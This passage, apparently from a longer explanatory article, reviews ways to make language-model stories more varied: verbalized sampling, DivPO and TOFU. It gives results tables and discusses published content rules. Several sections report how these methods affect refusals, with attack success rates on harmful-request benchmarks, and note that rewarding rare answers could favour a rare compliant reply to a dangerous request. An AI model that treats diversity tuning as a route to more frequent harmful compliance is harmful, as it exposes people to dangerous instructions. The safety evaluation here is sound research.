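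Human raters also saw more variety, which they scored on a scale from 1 to 4. Their scores rose from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories and from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes. Asking for a list without probabilities scored 2.76 for stories and 2.93 for jokes, so the probabilities seem to matter for stories but hardly for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse.

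Increasing variety can also lower quality. These results cover stories from five of the nine models tested, and an AI judge scored their quality.

| Model | Diversity, ordinary prompt | Diversity, verbalized sampling | Quality, ordinary prompt | Quality, verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 29.2 | 59.7 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8 | 34.8 | 43.8 | 37.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.0 | 32.4 | 62.2 | 58.9 |
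| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 | 34.6 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| o3 | 25.6 | 36.2 | 70.7 | 71.5 |

Quality fell by at least three points in six of the nine models, though Zhang and colleagues call it comparable. A variant that asks for five stories and then for more in later turns did better, lowering GPT-4.1's quality by less than one point.

They report that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones and lost less quality. Some newer models still lose quality, however. *Creative Priming* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling lowered judged quality from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4 and from 90.6 to 83.2 for the smaller GPT-5-nano. The paper's own method, in which a separate model writes eight creative prompts for each request, produced less variety than verbalized sampling but higher quality than ordinary prompting. Combining it with verbalized sampling gave the best balance of variety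 and quality.

*Gacha Decoding* (2026) found that verbalized sampling produced single sentences instead of stories unless the prompt set a target length. The method also generates five stories when someone wants only one. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* warns that methods for diversifying a small set of answers start to repeat themselves when a user keeps asking for more.

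Zhang and colleagues tested the safety of verbalized sampling with 353 harmful requests and six models. The average refusal rate was 98.22% with an ordinary prompt and 97.45% with verbalized sampling. The share of requests the models didn't refuse therefore rose from 1.8% to 2.6%, but the difference is smaller than the spread in the scores. When asked for the quickest way to start a fire in a redwood forest, a model gave several differently worded refusals.

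This is the best evidence that the choice between creativity and safety is at least partly false, because variety came back without any change to the safety training. But the test used openly harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the model is more likely to include a dangerous recipe when the user asks for five stories about a poisoner.

### Preferring the rare story among the good ones

A prompt helps only the people who use it, so other researchers have changed the training. Lanchantin and colleagues' diverse preference optimisation (DivPO, 2025) changes which pairs of answers a model learns from. The model writes several answers to a request, a reward model scores their quality, and a second measure scores their rarity. One measure of rarity is how low a probability the model assigns to each answer.

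Suppose a model has written four stories, with invented scores out of 10:

| Story | Quality | Rarity |
|---|---|---|
| A: a lighthouse keeper finds a letter | 9 | 2 |
| B: a village votes to abolish Tuesday | 8 | 8 |
| C: disconnected sentences about soup | 4 | 9 |
| D: a clumsy copy of the lighthouse story | 3 | 1 |

Ordinary preference tuning might pair the best story with the worst and train the model to prefer A to D, which makes lighthouses more common. DivPO first separates the good stories, here A and B, from the bad ones, C and D. It then takes the rarest good story, B, as the one to prefer and the most common bad story, D, as the one to reject. Training on that pair minimises the usual DPO loss:

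$$\ell=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(D)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(D)}\right)$$

π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before this stage, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the expression in brackets is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as B becomes more likely relative to D. Story A does not appear in the loss, so the loss does not directly reward the lighthouse.

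Adding the two scores would teach the model to prefer nonsense, because the nonsense about soup would get 13 and the lighthouse story 11. DivPO avoids this only if the reward model scores good writing above nonsense. If it gave the Tuesday story 3.5 for being too odd, the soup story would move into the good half and the model would be trained to imitate it.

Lanchantin and colleagues report 74.6% more diversity in stories, with quality similar to standard methods. Chung and colleagues (2025) keep the ordinary pairs but give more weight to those whose preferred story differs most from other stories written for the same prompt. If the weight were the rarity score divided by 10, a pair that preferred the Tuesday story would count four times as much as one that preferred the lighthouse story. Chung and colleagues report that their best 8-billion-parameter model matched the variety of a human-written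 collection and came close to GPT-4o in quality.

Two other methods from 2025 change what counts as a good example. As Song describes them, Spectrum Tuning trains a model on diverse valid outputs, and creative preference optimisation rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. Spectrum Tuning teaches a model the range of suitable answers without favouring unusual ones. Because creative preference optimisation does favour them, its reward for usefulness has to be strong enough to keep out nonsense.

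The main results of these four papers concern variety, quality and control over the output, not safety, and a preference for rare answers could weaken safety. If a model refuses a request for a bomb recipe in 15 of 16 samples and complies in the other, the recipe is the rarest answer. DivPO would reject it only if the reward model scored it low enough. A developer could avoid the problem by applying these methods only to harmless creative requests, but a classifier can flag a murder story as harmful, and murder stories are among those that most need more variety.

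In 2026, Sahu and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples chosen for their creativity. Its stories were still becoming more varied at 12,000 examples, the largest number tried. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to link different ways of answering to special tokens, and *PRISM* (2026) also aims to let users get variety on demand. Such a control might suit an assistant better than constant variety, since a developer could leave it off for medical questions and requests involving danger.

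### TOFU and its safety test

TOFU ("tempered focal loss") works during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that SFT narrows a model by making it neglect rare patterns in the tuning examples and forget some of what it learned in pretraining.

Ordinary SFT raises the probability p of each token in the example answer. TOFU multiplies the size of each adjustment by

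$$g(p)=(1-p)^{\gamma}-\gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

With γ at 3, the value used in the paper, this weight is 1.29 for a token with a probability of 0.1, 0.38 at 0.5 and 0.004 at 0.9. The model therefore learns mostly from tokens it gave a low probability, and little from stock phrases it already predicts well.

TOFU also uses a sharpened copy of the model's predictions, in which likely tokens get even higher probabilities. If the model gives one token 90% and another 10%, the copy gives the first 94%. Training therefore stops raising the probability of likely tokens sooner, which leaves more for the alternatives.

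In the main fiction test, models wrote ten endings for each of 100 very short stories. The first number in each cell is the overlap in wording among the endings, where lower means more varied. The second is an AI judge's quality score out of 5.

| Model | Base | Ordinary SFT | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 / 3.9 | 22.5 / 4.8 | 12.7 / 4.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 12.3 / 3.7 | 24.5 / 4.8 | 11.9 / 4.6 |
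| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 / 3.5 | 22.6 / 4.7 | 11.2 / 4.5 |

TOFU restored variety to about the base model's level and kept most of the gain in quality. Measures of wording can miss repeated plots, but TOFU also did better on a separate test that compared meanings. On average, 8.2 out of ten Mistral answers were distinct after TOFU, compared with 6.6 after ordinary SFT. On short general requests, TOFU recovered only part of the variety in wording.

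After ordinary SFT, seven of Mistral's ten printed jokes were the same two, about untrustworthy atoms and a chicken at a séance. After TOFU the jokes were much more varied, but they included the nonsensical claim that firefighters fight "because they have nine lives".

Klypa and Cherednichenko tested safety with 100 harmful requests from each of two collections and sampled ten answers to each. The most informative results are for Qwen3 and Phi-4, which already had safety training before this extra tuning. The figures are attack success rates.

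| Collection | Qwen3, ordinary SFT | Qwen3, TOFU | Phi-4, ordinary SFT | Phi-4, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious Instruct | 54.4% | 56.8% | 49.3% | 52.4% |
| HarmBench | 82.2% | 79.5% | 79.4% | 81.7% |

They conclude that TOFU does not make safe models more vulnerable, although the rate rose slightly in three of the four comparisons. The changes are small enough to be due to chance.

A more serious limitation is that even the models with ordinary SFT complied with at least about half of the requests. The tuning data consisted of general instructions, not safety examples, and the researchers did not report how the models behaved before tuning. Their results therefore suggest that TOFU is about as safe as ordinary SFT on the same data, but not that it can produce a safe assistant.

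TOFU might also be a poor way to teach refusals, because most refusals open with a few stock phrases and TOFU gives little weight to words the model already expects. Varied responses to dangerous requests are a problem if the model sometimes complies. A model that refuses a dangerous request 97% of the time has about a 26% chance of complying at least once in ten independent attempts. A developer could use TOFU for stories and ordinary SFT for safety examples, but Klypa and Cherednichenko did not try this. They also leave open how TOFU affects later reinforcement learning, which matters because OLMo's fiction lost most of its stylistic variety during preference tuning, after SFT.

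### What the published rules allow

Developers can also change what they ask a model to refuse. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. The February 2025 version prohibits erotica and extreme gore, except where a creative, historical, scientific or similar context makes them appropriate. It forbids sexual content involving minors in every context. In December 2025, OpenAI added stricter rules on romantic role play and graphic material for teenagers, which apply even to fiction.

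Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats refusing to engage with fiction as excessive caution. If a writer wants a realistic portrayal of a crime, Claude is supposed to weigh the value of the work against the chance that someone could use the details to do harm. But Anthropic's usage policy prohibits sexually explicit content, including erotic chat.

Both companies therefore allow dark themes in principle but are stricter about usable instructions and some sexual material. OpenAI's promised adult mode would have given verified adults more freedom, but the company reportedly shelved it in March 2026.

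Loosening a rule can stop a model from refusing a request, but it won't necessarily make the resulting stories more varied. Suppose a model used to refuse all murder stories and now writes them for adults. A thousand novelists could ask for one and all get a story in which the killer is a jealous brother. The new rule changed which requests the model accepts, but not how it spreads probability among the stories it could write. In the redwood fire example, by contrast, verbalized sampling varied the wording of the refusals but left the rule unchanged.

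Even a rule favoring originality may have little effect. Under the February 2025 Model Spec, the novelty of the idea matters more in a poem or story than how typical the work is. GPT-5.2 came out ten months later, and its stories were among those Thennal D K and Hatzel found so alike. Even when they asked for something different, GPT-5.2's stories were especially likely to resemble the rest. A written aim affects a model only to the extent that training rewards following it, and raters who like familiar prose may reward the opposite.

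### When the base model already has favourites

The main objection to all these methods is that they may treat only part of the problem. Fortier and colleagues found that an untuned model can already favour the river as an image for time when a prompt makes it sound like an assistant. If raters' taste for the typical only strengthens preferences the base model already has, removing the effect of that taste would still leave those preferences. The same limit applies to verbalized sampling, which, as Zhang and colleagues explain it, aims to recover what the base model learned.

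Jang and colleagues' experiments support part of this objection. Their base models were unreliable too, and all three failed both of the tasks with five unequal options. The researchers also varied how much of the tuning they applied to a model's weights, keeping the prompt the same. Qwen2.5's answers were off target by an average of 0.459 with the full tuning and 0.198 with none, so tuning accounted for more than half of the error but not all.

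*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* attributes more of the loss of variety to alignment, which it identifies as the likely root cause. In its tests on book reviews and computer code, changing the prompt or the sampling did not solve the problem. If alignment is the cause, the right remedy would be to change the training. But verbalized sampling, a prompting method, has since recovered much of the lost variety, so the failure of simpler prompts is weak evidence about the cause.

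Training that rewards rarity can in principle move a model beyond what the base model usually writes, but DivPO can reward only stories the model generates. If a plot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in each story, a set of 16 samples has less than a 2% chance of including it. Chung and colleagues avoid this limit by training on stories written by people, which can contain plots the model would almost never generate. Their approach needs plenty of unusual human fiction, and it could still fail if the model treats those stories as exceptions. Fortier and colleagues' model did this when it was given text saying that time is a sandwich and continued to describe time as a river.
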